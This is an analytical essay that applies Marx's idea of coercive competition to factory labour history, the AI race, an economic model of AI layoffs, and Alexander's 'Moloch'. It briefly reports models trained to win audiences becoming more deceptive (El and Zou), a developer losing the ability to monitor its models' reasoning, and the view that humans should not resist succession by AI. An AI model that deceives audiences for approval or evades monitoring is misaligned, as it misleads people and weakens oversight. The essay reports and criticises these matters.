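Marx gives his evidence for coercive competition in a footnote to the passage about good and ill will. Early in 1863, 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for "some legislative enactment" to limit the hours that children worked. They deplored the existing conditions but said that no "scheme of agreement between the manufacturers" could prevent them. Marx takes this as proof that competition prevented the owners from limiting hours voluntarily. The firms petitioned during a government inquiry into children's employment. After the inquiry's first report, Parliament brought all earthenware manufacture under the Factory Acts.

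The potters' request fits the prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm would break an agreement even if the others kept it. It also fits the more hopeful trust game, because it is hard to stay confident that so many firms will all cooperate. A firm that was 97 per cent sure that each of the other 25 would keep an agreement would be only about 47 per cent sure that all of them would, and other potteries had not signed. A law solves the problem in either case. Some AI companies now ask governments for rules on similar grounds. The signatories may also have had a commercial motive. Wedgwood could probably afford to replace children's labour more easily than a small pottery could, so a law might have given Wedgwood an advantage over smaller rivals.

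The same footnote describes a voluntary agreement that went wrong. When the price of cotton rose during a busy period, manufacturers in Blackburn, in Lancashire, agreed to shorten working time in their mills until around November 1871. The richer firms, which both spun and wove, used the reduced output to expand their own business and made large profits at the expense of the small firms. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign. They wanted the law to restrain their larger rivals, which the agreement had failed to do.

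Marx calls Blackburn the more striking case, and it shows how an agreement can leave its weaker members worse off. But the owners were responding to expensive cotton, not trying to protect anyone's health, and firms that cut output together can also keep the price of their cloth up. Smith would have recognised it as the kind of "contrivance to raise prices" he had warned about. The potters are better evidence on safety, although they describe an agreement that they expected to fail and had not tried.

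### The Factory Acts

Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but, Marx reports, voted no money to enforce them. According to a later official report, employers before 1833 worked children all night, all day, or both, as they pleased. The Factory Act of 1833 was the first with any force. It covered cotton, wool, flax and silk mills and prohibited night work for everyone under 18. People aged 13 to 17 could work up to 12 hours a day and children aged 9 to 12 up to 8, though Parliament took three years to phase in the children's limit. Government inspectors published half-yearly reports, from which Marx took much of his evidence.

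Mill owners soon found a way round it. The Act let them use young workers at any time between 5:30 a.m. and 8:30 p.m., so they split up each child's hours and moved children between rooms, and later between factories. An inspector who found a child at work in the evening could not tell how long the child had worked that day. The inspectors told the Home Secretary in 1844 that this relay system made the law unenforceable. Some owners who had obeyed the Act also complained to Parliament about the "immoral competition" of those who hadn't.

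An Act of 1844 dealt with the relays by counting everyone's hours from the moment the first child started in the morning, according to a public clock. It also limited women to 12 hours. In 1847 Parliament set a limit of 10 hours for women and young people from May 1848. Employers cut wages, by at least a quarter where they could, and encouraged workers to petition for repeal. The inspector Leonard Horner and his staff questioned 10,270 men in 181 Lancashire factories and found about 70 per cent in favour of 10 hours. Many who were working longer told him that they would rather have shorter hours and less pay, but that others would immediately take their places if they refused the longer hours. Like the potters, the workers could not shorten the day by acting individually.

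The owners then brought the relays back, openly defying the law. Many of the local magistrates who heard the cases were mill owners. In Stockport a cotton spinner named Eskrigge proposed a relay scheme, which the inspector rejected. A few months later another spinner, Robinson, came before the magistrates for using an identical scheme. Eskrigge presided over the bench of four, three of them cotton spinners. They acquitted Robinson, and Eskrigge then introduced the scheme in his own mill. Horner brought ten prosecutions in seven districts and won the magistrates' support in one. In February 1850 a higher court, the Court of Exchequer, ruled that the wording of the 1844 Act made its ban on relays meaningless.

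Workers held threatening meetings across Lancashire and Yorkshire. Some owners were unhappy too, because the law now varied from one parish to the next and country mills could not find enough people to run relays. In August 1850 Parliament passed a compromise that set weekday work for women and young people at ten and a half hours, between six in the morning and six in the evening. Relays became impossible because everyone started and stopped together, and in 1853 Parliament closed the remaining gap for children. Adult men in most mills got shorter hours as well, since they could not run the machines alone.

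Evasion continued on a smaller scale. Horner calculated that an owner who took a few extra minutes from workers at each end of the day and at every meal gained 5 hours and 40 minutes a week, or 27 working days a year. One employer told an inspector that ten extra minutes a day would be worth £1,000 a year to him. Inspectors reported in 1856 that owners considered the chance of getting caught and the small fines, and found that cheating was still profitable.

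Marx nevertheless thought the Acts had worked. He describes the "wonderful development" of the regulated industries from 1853 to 1860 alongside the physical and moral recovery of their workers. He calls English cotton, since the Act of 1850, "the model industry of England", and quotes an inspector's finding that Prussian factory workers worked at least ten hours a week more than English ones. But he acknowledges that the mills were still unhealthy. Official figures for Blackburn in 1861 gave a death rate from lung disease of 708 per 100,000 men, compared with 305 in healthy farming districts.

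### What the Acts show about reform

The Factory Acts are evidence that reform within capitalism is possible. The law shortened the working day while private owners kept their mills and went on competing for profit, and the industry grew. Employers had warned that only relays could preserve Britain's industrial supremacy under a ten-hour limit. Silk manufacturers had said in 1833 that they would have to close if they could not work children of any age for ten hours a day. The cotton boom of the 1850s discredited the warning about supremacy, although Britain's lead in machinery may have let its industry bear costs that a weaker one could not.

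The LibreTexts university textbook *Capital part 2* introduces Marx's chapters on accumulation as a case for why reform "is not really an option". That is hard to reconcile with his chapter on the working day, unless reform means removing competitive pressure itself. The Factory Acts limited working hours but left employers other ways to gain an advantage. In chapter 15, Marx describes machinery as a means of producing surplus value and argues that employers who could no longer lengthen the day ran their machines faster and gave each worker more of them to tend. On this view, a law can protect people from a particular harm, but owners will keep looking for savings that the law does not yet cover.

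Reform also took half a century, from the first Act to the closing of the last large loophole in the textile mills, and it needed unusual allies. Marx credits the workers' movement above all, but he also describes a split between manufacturers and landowners. Manufacturers who wanted to repeal the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept bread expensive, promised a ten-hour day to win workers' support. After repeal in 1846, the landowners' party helped pass the Ten Hours Act, partly out of revenge. This answers some of Smith's pessimism about legislatures, since rich interests may fail to block a law when they are fighting each other. But people who face a sudden and irreversible danger can't count on having fifty years to pass reforms, or on the rich being divided.

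Some economic historians think Marx gave the law too much credit. Clark Nardinelli, in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980), argued that the share of children in the textile workforce was already falling before 1833 because newer machinery needed fewer small helpers and rising incomes let families keep their children at home. He thought the Act sped up a decline that would have happened anyway. Howard Marvel, in *Factory Regulation* (1977), argued that the 1833 Act favoured large steam-powered mills over water-powered country mills, which needed long hours to make up for time lost when the stream was low.

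If Nardinelli is right, competition helped reduce child labour by making children less profitable to employ. That was fortunate, because the early spinning machines had made children more profitable, and the search for cheaper methods doesn't guarantee that the next one will be better for workers. His argument also applies better to the number of children at work than to the length of the day, since owners would hardly have fought for two years to keep the relays if the ten-hour limit had cost them nothing. Marvel's account fits Marx's theory fairly well, since it treats regulation as another way for firms to compete, but it gives reason to doubt that employers who ask for regulation are public-spirited.

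### Fewer and larger firms

Later in the book Marx argues that accumulation leads to fewer, larger firms. Each firm that reinvests its profits grows, which he calls concentration. Firms also absorb or ruin one another, which he calls centralisation. They compete by cutting prices, and low prices depend on large-scale production, so big firms usually beat small ones. The amount of money needed to enter a trade also rises. Credit and joint-stock companies speed up centralisation by putting many people's savings under one control. Marx thought the world would still be without railways if it had waited for individual fortunes to grow large enough to build them. In chapter 32 he sums up the tendency as "One capitalist always kills many". He expected it to end with a few magnates facing a large, organised working class that would take their property.

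Crises speed up the process by ruining weaker firms. Marx, in *Capital Vol. III Part III*, links them to a falling rate of profit. Suppose a firm spends £50 on wages and £50 on materials and machines, and its workers produce surplus value equal to their wages. Its profit is £50 on £100 spent, or 50 per cent. If competition pushes it to spend £80 on materials and machines and only £20 on wages, the surplus falls to £20 and the rate of profit to 20 per cent. Small owners cannot survive at the lower rate, and larger ones take over their capital.

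Crises also lead firms to treat workers worse. In the slump of 1857–58, Horner counted 122 mills in his district that had closed for good and 143 standing idle, yet he still found others working illegal overtime. He thought bad trade itself tempted unscrupulous owners to break the law, since they could make up some of their losses that way. So a firm may be most likely to cut corners when it is struggling, which matters for any plan that relies on companies keeping their promises.

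Centralisation creates a difficulty for people who use Marx to explain races. If competition eliminates most competitors, it should eventually weaken the compulsion it puts on firms. Two or three surviving firms can watch each other more easily than 26 potteries could, and a sole survivor has no rival to fear. A sole survivor could still push costs onto the public, and it would have more political power to resist a law. But the problem would then be monopoly, and Marx's arithmetic of the twelve articles would no longer explain the firm's behaviour.

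### What survives without the labour theory of value

Marx held that the value of a commodity depends on the labour time that society normally needs to produce it. Most economists now reject this theory, and his explanation of profit depends on it. In the chapter 12 example, an hour's labour creates sixpence of value, so the worker produces the value of his 5-shilling wage in 10 hours and works the last 2 for nothing. Someone who rejects the labour theory can still call this arrangement unfair, but needs a different argument to claim that all profit is unpaid labour.

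The falling rate of profit also depends on the theory, because profits shrink in Marx's calculation only if labour alone produces surplus. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved that if real wages stay the same and firms adopt only methods that lower their costs, the general rate of profit cannot fall. Marxists have disputed whether his assumptions suit a real economy. The law is too contested to be a sound basis for predicting catastrophe.

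Marx's coercive laws of competition hold almost unchanged without his labour theory of value. The table above contains only prices, wages and the cost of materials, and a rival who keeps the old method loses money whatever the source of profit. The labour theory affects only the final price. Marx gets ninepence by counting hours of labour. Smith's natural price, which covers costs plus the ordinary rate of profit, is nearly the same. The firms originally made 1 shilling on an outlay of 11, and if they earn that rate on the new outlay of 17 shillings, the price settles at just over ninepence farthing. The potters' petition doesn't depend on any theory of value either.

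### Marx and Smith

Smith and Marx therefore agreed on the central mechanism, which is that competition forces prices down towards costs regardless of what sellers want and produces results nobody intended. Both distrusted owners as a class and expected them to have too much influence over Parliament. Both also accepted that the law must sometimes restrain a trade. Smith's example was the requirement to build party walls, and Marx's was the ten-hour limit on the working day. Marx accepted that capitalism was productive, and thought that owners, in their obsession with expansion, created the material conditions for a freer society.

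Smith and Marx differ over who gains from falling prices. Smith emphasized the gain to customers, because he thought all production existed for their benefit. Marx argued that if the cheaper goods are things that workers buy, such as shirts, employers can pay lower wages without reducing workers' living standards. In Marx's example, when a day's wage falls from 5 shillings to 3, every employer's surplus rises from 1 shilling to 3. No shirtmaker intends this, so it resembles Smith's invisible hand, except that it benefits employers as a class. How much of the gain employers keep depends on whether workers can raise their real wages, as they did over the long run in industrial countries.

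Smith and Marx also disagreed about growth. Smith treated savings as money that ends up paying productive workers, so more capital meant more employment. Marx objected that part of every investment buys machines and materials. Smith had in effect already answered that the makers of those machines also pay wages, and so on down the line, but Marx thought the words "and so on" hid the difficulty. Marx argued that the share of capital spent on wages keeps shrinking, and that machinery can put people out of work even while the economy expands.

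On competition, Smith and Marx disagreed most about how long it lasts. Smith thought more capital brought more rivals and lower profits, and he blamed monopoly mainly on bad laws, secrecy and collusion. In his 1844 notebooks, Marx argued from the economists' own words that competition necessarily gathers capital into a few hands and restores monopoly "in a more terrible form". Each has been right about some industries. Where large scale brings large savings, as on the railways, a few firms have tended to dominate, while trades such as restaurants still have thousands of small ones.

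Smith and Marx therefore wanted different remedies. Smith would have the law ban a dangerous practice for everyone and let owners compete in other ways. Marx supported such laws, and the International Working Men's Association, to which he belonged, called a limit on working hours a "preliminary condition" for any further improvement. But he expected a lasting solution only when the producers held the land and the means of production in common. The three-page chapter that predicts this change does not explain how common owners would choose between their own output and the safety of strangers.

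## The argument that capitalism makes AI development dangerous

In January 2024 the American socialist magazine Jacobin ran *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024), a cover story on whether AI could wipe out humanity. Lovely complained that the left had ignored the danger and offered a socialist explanation of it. He wrote that companies chasing profit would keep "externalizing risks the rest of us never agreed to bear".

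His main example was Google. When Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Google declared a "code red" and rushed out its chatbot Bard, although employees objected and called it "a pathological liar". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubted that intentions mattered much under such intense competition. Marx had said much the same about the good or ill will of the individual capitalist.

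Lovely also describes how companies with other aims come to depend on profit. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all began as independent organisations with a mission. By 2024 Google owned DeepMind, Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and Anthropic had taken up to $6 billion from Google and Amazon. A developer at one leading company told Lovely that its leaders expected AI to make money obsolete and wanted profit mainly to attract funds, but that investors then pressed for profit. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, whose duty was to humanity rather than investors, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft and the staff got him reinstated within a week. Lovely takes this as a victory for money, though he reports that the board acted because it distrusted Altman, not because of an immediate safety concern.

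Nick Couldry made a broader claim in Jacobin in November 2026. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue the goals people intend. Couldry argues that failures of alignment are a symptom of a "deeper misalignment" between human life and computing built for economic ends, including "abstract efficiency". As evidence, he cites a September essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that the company was losing its ability to monitor its models' reasoning. The chief scientist proposed only to pace the work, because he considered self-improving AI the only way to stay at the frontier. In a conference talk summarised on snurb.info, Couldry called AI the corporate capture of the human mind. In his view, even a perfectly obedient model could do great harm, because it would obey a company seeking profit.

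Couldry writes that the technology is "always aligned to optimizing profit", but he also reports that OpenAI withdrew its GPT-6.1 Astra model shortly before release, three weeks after the essay. He doubts that a company would do this under greater pressure, such as just before a stock market flotation. He may be right, but the withdrawal casts doubt on "always", unless it was the profitable choice. If we treat every decision a company makes as profit-seeking, no evidence could count against his claim.

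### Disagreements on the left

Many socialists reject the prediction of extinction that Lovely and Couldry take seriously. Wittekindt argues that developers have improved their models mainly by adding data and computing power, an approach that will run into bottlenecks, and that the models' abilities come from human knowledge they have absorbed. The second point is weak, since people also learn what others know and then go beyond it. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that the warnings are advertising, because a machine that could end humanity sounds worth an enormous investment. Lovely had already answered a similar charge by pointing out that only one of the nearly 700 people who signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk ran a publicly traded company. But the heads of OpenAI and other leading AI developers also signed, and they needed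 investors.

A day after publishing Seymour's article, Jacobin ran the opposite view. Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) urges the left to stop dismissing the danger and confront it with organised labour and state regulation. In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, Villarreal (2026) accepts more of the industry's forecast than most Marxists do, arguing that current methods are on track for AGI "with all the associated risks". The World Socialist Web Site's *Behind the “A.I. Catastrophe” stampede* (2026) agrees that profit-seeking companies are creating real dangers, but argues that the panic helps the US government tie AI to its foreign policy and keep it out of democratic control.

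In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick worries about AI that works as intended, and calls literal extinction "esoteric". He is a lawyer for plaintiffs suing AI companies, and he thinks a regulated market economy supports democracy. He fears that AI will concentrate capital, and that people who lose their economic importance will also lose their political influence. He borrows an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. After California's tomato growers adopted a mechanical harvester that worked very well but that only the richer growers could afford, the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared. Butterick fears that AI's political effects will be irreversible, which could make them a catastrophe even if nobody died.

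These writers also disagree about what is at fault. Couldry blames the purposes that computing serves. Wittekindt blames ownership, arguing that AI is the product of humanity's "collective, historical labour" and that a few monopolies have taken it without payment. For Phillips and Villarreal, the main issue is class power, meaning whether workers or owners will control the technology.

If developers' purposes were the whole problem, a non-profit developer should be safe. OpenAI began as a non-profit, but Lovely's account suggests that it could not raise enough money without investors who wanted a return. This favours the explanations based on ownership and power. Wittekindt's complaint, however, is mostly about who gets paid. Companies would have the same reason to hurry if they paid every author whose work they used, and a true monopoly would have less reason to hurry.

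### The AI layoff trap

The most precise version of the argument is about jobs rather than safety. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses conventional economics to show how firms can knowingly harm themselves. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the worker then has less to spend, and every firm in the industry shares the lost sales.

In their model, *N* identical firms each decide what share of their tasks to automate. A firm's profit is

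π = π₀ + *L*(*sa* − *ℓā* − ½*ka*²)

where π₀ is its profit if nobody automates, *L* is its number of tasks, *a* is the share it automates, and *ā* is the average share across the industry. The firm saves *s* on each automated task. For each one, the industry loses *ℓ* in sales, which is the wage, times the fraction of it that a laid-off worker fails to replace, times the fraction of income that workers spend on the industry's goods. The last term is the cost of fitting AI into the business. That cost rises as the firm moves on to harder tasks, and *k* measures how steeply.

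The saving depends on the firm's own choice, *a*, but the lost sales depend on the average, *ā*, and one firm's tasks are only 1/*N* of the total. The firm therefore counts a loss of *ℓ*/*N* per task and stops automating at *a* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*. Firms that chose together to maximise their total profit would count all of *ℓ* and stop at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The difference is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, provided both levels are between zero and 100 per cent. Rivals' choices do not appear in the formula for *a*, so a firm that knew all their plans would still automate the same amount.

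An example using one set of values from the paper assumes a wage of $1,000 a week. Seven firms can each replace a worker with AI that costs $300, saving $700. Laid-off workers replace 30 per cent of their income, so they lose $700. Workers spend half their income on the industry's goods, so each automated job costs the industry $350 in sales, and the firm that automated it bears $50 of that loss. The cost of integrating one more task starts at zero and rises by $10 for each percentage point of tasks already automated. Each firm keeps automating until that cost reaches $650, at 65 per cent of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would stop at 35 per cent.

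The table shows the change in one firm's weekly profit for each original job, compared with no automation anywhere.

| | This firm automates 35% | This firm automates 65% |
|---|---|---|
| **The other six automate 35%** | $61 | $106 |
| **The other six automate 65%** | −$29 | $16 |

With only these two choices, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the others do, a firm earns $45 more by choosing 65 per cent, but if they all choose it, each earns $16 instead of $61. Workers lose more. Their average income across the original jobs, including what laid-off people earn elsewhere, falls from $1,000 to $755 at the lower level of automation and to $545 at the higher.

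More competitors make the problem worse, because each firm bears a smaller part of the loss. A monopolist would bear all of it and automate only 35 per cent of its tasks. Two firms would automate 52.5 per cent, seven would automate 65, and a very large number would approach 70. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the problem to be worst in industries with many firms. But going from one firm to two already produces half of the greatest possible excess, so industries with only a few firms have the problem too.

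More capable AI also widens the gap. If AI produces more per task than a person, each firm hopes to win customers from its rivals by automating further. When all the firms do this, none gains market share, and all have automated more. The paper calls this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

### Why a tax works when other remedies fail

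Some popular remedies fail in the model because they don't change a firm's decision about whether to automate another job. A universal basic income adds a fixed amount to the industry's sales, but a firm still saves $700 and loses $50 when it automates a job. A tax on profits takes the same fraction at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same. Basic income might make the problem worse by raising profits and attracting more firms.

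Other measures help a little. If retraining let laid-off workers replace 60 per cent of their income instead of 30, the gap between how much firms automate when they decide separately and when they decide jointly would shrink from 30 percentage points to about 17. The gap would close only if workers replaced all their lost income. Falling wages make automation less attractive, but they end the problem only when people earn little more than the machines cost. Giving workers a share of profits restores some sales, but even if workers received all the profits, the seven firms would still automate 61 per cent of their tasks. No firm would voluntarily share its profits to raise sales, since most of the extra sales would go to its rivals.

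An agreement between firms looks more promising but would be hard to keep. If six of the seven firms chose together, those six would automate only 40 per cent of their tasks. However, each member gains by breaking the agreement, and the others cannot easily see how much it has automated. Automation is also hard to reverse, so punishing a cheat in later rounds does less good than in an ordinary repeated game.

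A tax on each automated task works because it directly changes a firm's decision to automate. The tax should equal the loss that the firm imposes on its rivals, which is $300 in the example. The firm then gains 700 − 50 − 300 = $350 from automating a task, before integration costs, and stops once it has automated 35 per cent of its tasks. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the tax needed later. It would have to measure automation, but it can demand payroll records that rivals never see. If only one country introduced the tax, the work might move abroad.

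In the paper's most extreme outcome, firms replace everybody, although they would all earn more by replacing nobody. This can happen only if AI saves a firm less per task than the industry loses in sales. In the example, AI would have to cost more than $650 to replace a $1,000 wage, so the extreme case becomes less likely as AI gets cheaper. The model also measures money, not goods. In its basic version, firms produce the same output whether people or AI do the work, so when sales fall, prices fall too, and buyers get the same goods for less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a vulnerability, not diagnosed a crisis. The sign of a crisis would be profits falling during mass layoffs.

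### Is it Marx?

John Ganz writes in his newsletter, Unpopular Front, that he cannot follow the paper's mathematics but recognises its idea as Marx's coercive competition, put in the language of conventional economics. In both accounts, each firm acts sensibly, whatever its owner's character, and together the firms damage the conditions they all depend on. Ganz imagines a kind employer who lays off some of his workers because otherwise he would go out of business and lay off all of them.

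Ganz concedes that the problem is closer to one that concerned the economist John Maynard Keynes than to Marx's argument about crises, which involves labour, value and the rate of profit. Keynes worried that wages are a cost to the firm that pays them but also the income with which workers buy other firms' products.

The pressure on firms also differs. In Marx's example of the twelve articles, a firm that keeps the old method loses money because the innovator undercuts it. In the basic layoff model, every firm sells the same amount at the same price, so no firm undercuts another. A firm that holds back loses sales because its rivals have automated, but it would lose them even if it automated too. By holding back, it gives up a saving but loses no customers to its rivals, so it is tempted more than coerced. The version with more productive AI is closer to Marx because firms compete for market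 share. Marx also expected competition to end with a few giant firms, which would reduce the problem in this model.

Ganz thinks the work of James Crotty, an economist who combined Marx and Keynes, fits the AI industry better. Crotty described investments that firms make out of fear. A company may think a technology is overrated and expect the whole industry to lose by overspending on it, but still invest because staying out while its rivals spend billions seems riskier. This applies both to companies that build AI and to those that buy it.

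Ganz calls the proposed tax "kind of milquetoast" and would prefer society to coordinate investment. If the aim is to maximise the industry's profit, the right tax gives the same result as coordination. Coordination makes a difference if the planners also care about workers. With the numbers above, planners who valued a dollar of workers' income half as much as a dollar of profit would allow no automation. But they would be ignoring what buyers gain from lower prices.

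### Capital as an artificial intelligence

Some writers compare capital itself to a badly aligned AI. Lovely cites a research group, the AI Objectives Institute, that views capitalism and AI as two examples of a misaligned optimiser, a system that pursues one measure at the expense of everything the measure leaves out. In *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, Carissimo and Korecki (2024) develop the comparison into a formal model based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward. Each unit of capital makes certain actions possible, some actions produce more units, and whoever controls the capital acts to increase it. More capital makes more actions possible, so the process feeds itself, as in Marx's M–C–M′.

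The comparison captures how an economy can produce results that most of its members dislike. Carissimo and Korecki point out that most people want to protect the environment and avoid wars, yet capital grows by damaging nature and selling arms. They concede that it can also grow through investments that improve nature, and that trade does better in peacetime. This concession is important because it means that laws and prices can change which actions are profitable. The model cannot show that real economies maximise capital, since it assumes that they do. Butterick more cautiously compares the economy to the Colorado River, which carved the Grand Canyon without any intent. Many small economic decisions can likewise produce a large result that nobody sought.

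The English philosopher Nick Land has a similar picture of capital but welcomes what the left fears. Carissimo and Korecki quote his view that capitalism promotes itself: "Growth is its essence." According to Lovely, Land wanted to intensify capitalism to reach a posthuman future powered by AI. In 2023 an online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, popularized a version of this idea in Silicon Valley. Land's agreement with the left about how capital behaves is only weak evidence for that view, since he was extending Marx's imagery. But his followers show that some people would build dangerous systems out of conviction, as do scientists such as Richard Sutton, who has said that "we should not resist succession" by AI.

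### Which steps need capitalism?

*Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) makes a distinction that helps to test the argument. Losing control of a powerful model is a technological problem, because it could also happen in a state laboratory, whereas releasing a model too early to satisfy investors is a problem of capitalism. The steps of the argument can be sorted in a similar way.

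| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Whoever builds advanced AI first gains a great deal | A prize, whether money, security or fame |
| The builder bears only part of the harm | People outside the decision |
| Nobody can afford to slow down alone | Rivals, and no authority that restrains them all |
| Developers need money from investors who want a return | Private capital |
| People who lose their jobs lose their income | Wage labour |
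| Developers resist laws that would restrain them | Organisations with political influence |

The first three steps are enough to produce a dangerous race, and none of them depends on capitalism. The Soviet Union had no private capitalists and still raced the United States to build nuclear weapons. Couldry's own list of causes includes national competition, which would continue without the profit motive. The last step does not depend on capitalism either, although private wealth makes resistance easier.

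Wage labour matters to the layoff trap but not to the argument about safety. Even in the layoff trap, private ownership explains less than it seems to, since giving workers all the profits barely reduces automation. But that calculation assumes managers still maximise profit, and workers who could vote on their own layoffs might decide differently.

AI developers' need for investors is the best reason to blame capitalism in particular. Lovely reports that companies invested more than $600 billion in AI between 2020 and 2022, and Butterick cites an estimate of $700 billion in capital spending for 2026 alone. Investors provide this money because they expect to profit, and they can withdraw support from a developer that holds back. Capitalism has therefore probably made the race faster and brought more companies into it. This conclusion fits Lovely's section heading "Capitalism Makes It Worse"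 better than his closing description of the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity".

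## The argument that rivalry of any kind is to blame

If a dangerous race can start without private capital, capitalism may be only one case of a wider problem. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) is the best-known statement of this view. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, took the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", in which the god of child sacrifice stands for whatever makes modern life cruel. Many readers think Ginsberg meant capitalism. Alexander thinks capitalism is a big part of the answer but "doesn't quite fit", because he finds the same pattern where nobody owns any capital.

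The pattern is a race to the bottom among competitors of any kind, whether they want sales, votes or territory. When they can get more of what they want by giving up something else they value, those who make the sacrifice pull ahead, and the rest have to do the same or drop out. Alexander lists fourteen examples, and capitalism is the fifth. Others include arms races, cancer, and governments that cut taxes and regulations to attract businesses.

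One example is a lake with a thousand fish farms. In clean water each would earn $1,000 a month, but every farm that pollutes costs every farm $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. If every farm uses a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own pollution, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. He gains the same $299 however many of the others filter, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players.

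Unlike the fish farmers, the rats in another of Alexander's examples don't need to understand what they are doing. A few rats reach an island full of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until food runs short, and then the rats that give up art to search for food leave more offspring. After some generations no rat makes art, though none wanted that result. Alexander thinks both processes affect firms. A clothing manufacturer may run a sweatshop because he fears cheaper rivals, and if he refuses, they may bankrupt him and take his customers. Alexander says he knows very little about Marx but thinks Marx understood this very well.

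An experiment with language models offers some evidence that the pattern extends beyond markets. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. In advertising, sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent. In elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and on social media, 7.5 per cent more engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. However, a monopolist who trained a model to please an audience might get similar results, so the results may have more to do with pursuing approval than with rivalry.

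Some of Alexander's examples are not traps. He includes subsidies to corporations, which he says nobody supports on principle, but a critic pointed out that the corporations and their employees do want them. A policy that benefits some people at others' expense is an ordinary conflict of interest, and better coordination would not end it. Similarly, if some investors or governments expect to come out ahead in the AI race even after accounting for the risk, the race is not a trap for them.

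### What holds the process back

Alexander also asks why life is not already much worse, and gives four reasons. Spare resources let competitors keep things they don't need, as the first rats kept their art. Physical limits make some sacrifices useless, since a slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them. Many competitions reward people for serving others. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia, however ruthless its owner, has to grow coffee that Americans will drink and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take. Finally, people coordinate through governments, professional codes, friendships and religions, which punish those who cheat.

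Alexander expects technology to weaken all four. If the plantation finds a pesticide that makes customers ill without their knowing why, the market no longer protects them. If a robot picks coffee more cheaply, the owner no longer has a reason to please workers. Governments can step in, but officials compete for office and countries compete with each other. He concludes that only a single power with good values, perhaps a superintelligent AI, could end the process for good. He admits that giving one ruler control risks another Stalin. He describes a monarch as someone who has permanently won every competition, but readers objected that monarchs never stop competing because they have to keep generals and officials loyal.

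*Moloch Hasn't Won*, a later essay written in reply, uses the pesticide story to show how gloomy this reasoning can become. Other critics say that Alexander assumes too much selfishness. Families and friends cooperate without a ruler, and Canada and Mexico live beside the United States without armies that could stop an invasion. In *Prisoners and Their Dilemma* (2013), Menusch Khadjavi and Andreas Lange had inmates of a German women's prison play the prisoner's dilemma for small rewards. When both players chose at the same time, 56 per cent of inmates cooperated, compared with 37 per cent of students.

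How much kindness is needed depends on what the filter costs and how many farms it protects. One critic suggested assuming that people are 95 per cent selfish instead of completely selfish. Suppose each fish farmer values a dollar for a neighbour at 5 cents of his own money. A filter costs him $299 a month, after counting his own $1 of benefit, and gives the other 999 farms $1 each. Their gain is worth about $50 to him, so he still pollutes. He would buy the filter only if he valued his neighbours' dollars at about 30 cents or more. But if the filter gave $1 to each of 10,000 farms, 5 cents would be enough.

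By this reasoning, even slight concern for others should be enough to stop an AI developer who endangers billions of people. But a company that stops may prevent nothing if a rival builds the same system a few months later, whereas each farmer's filter keeps some pollution out of the lake whatever the other farmers do. Concern for others can even encourage racing, because a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals has a reason to stay ahead of them. The critics are right that people often escape Alexander's traps, but their reply is weakest where one competitor's restraint makes little difference.

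### The Soviet record

The Soviet Union had no capitalist firms competing for profit, yet it caused some of the worst technological and environmental disasters of the twentieth century. This shows that abolishing private capital does not make a country safe. The Soviet record supports Alexander's argument only where rivalry caused the harm, and Soviet managers had other reasons to be careless, since they had to meet production targets and secrecy protected them from criticism.

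Germ weapons are the clearest case of rivalry abroad. The United States renounced them in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. It then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that it founded soon afterwards. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. He recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed the American announcement, so the Soviet Union was competing with an American programme that had already ended.

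In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) documented 66 deaths and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. According to Alibek, workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Rivalry explains why the laboratory was making anthrax, but the leak was a blunder that might also have happened at a vaccine factory, and secrecy kept the public from learning its cause.

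Plutonium is a better comparison because both sides made it. The Soviet Union built its Mayak plant in the Urals in a hurry to end the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. From 1949 the plant poured radioactive waste into the Techa river, which villagers relied on for water, and in 1957 a waste tank exploded. The American government owned the plant at Hanford, in Washington State, and hired private companies to run it. Kate Brown, in *Plutopia* (2013), estimates that each plant released at least 200 million curies of radioactivity over four decades, several times as much as Chernobyl. Countries with opposite economic systems contaminated their own land on a similar scale while racing each other. Both plants also worked in secret, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the race from the effect of secrecy.

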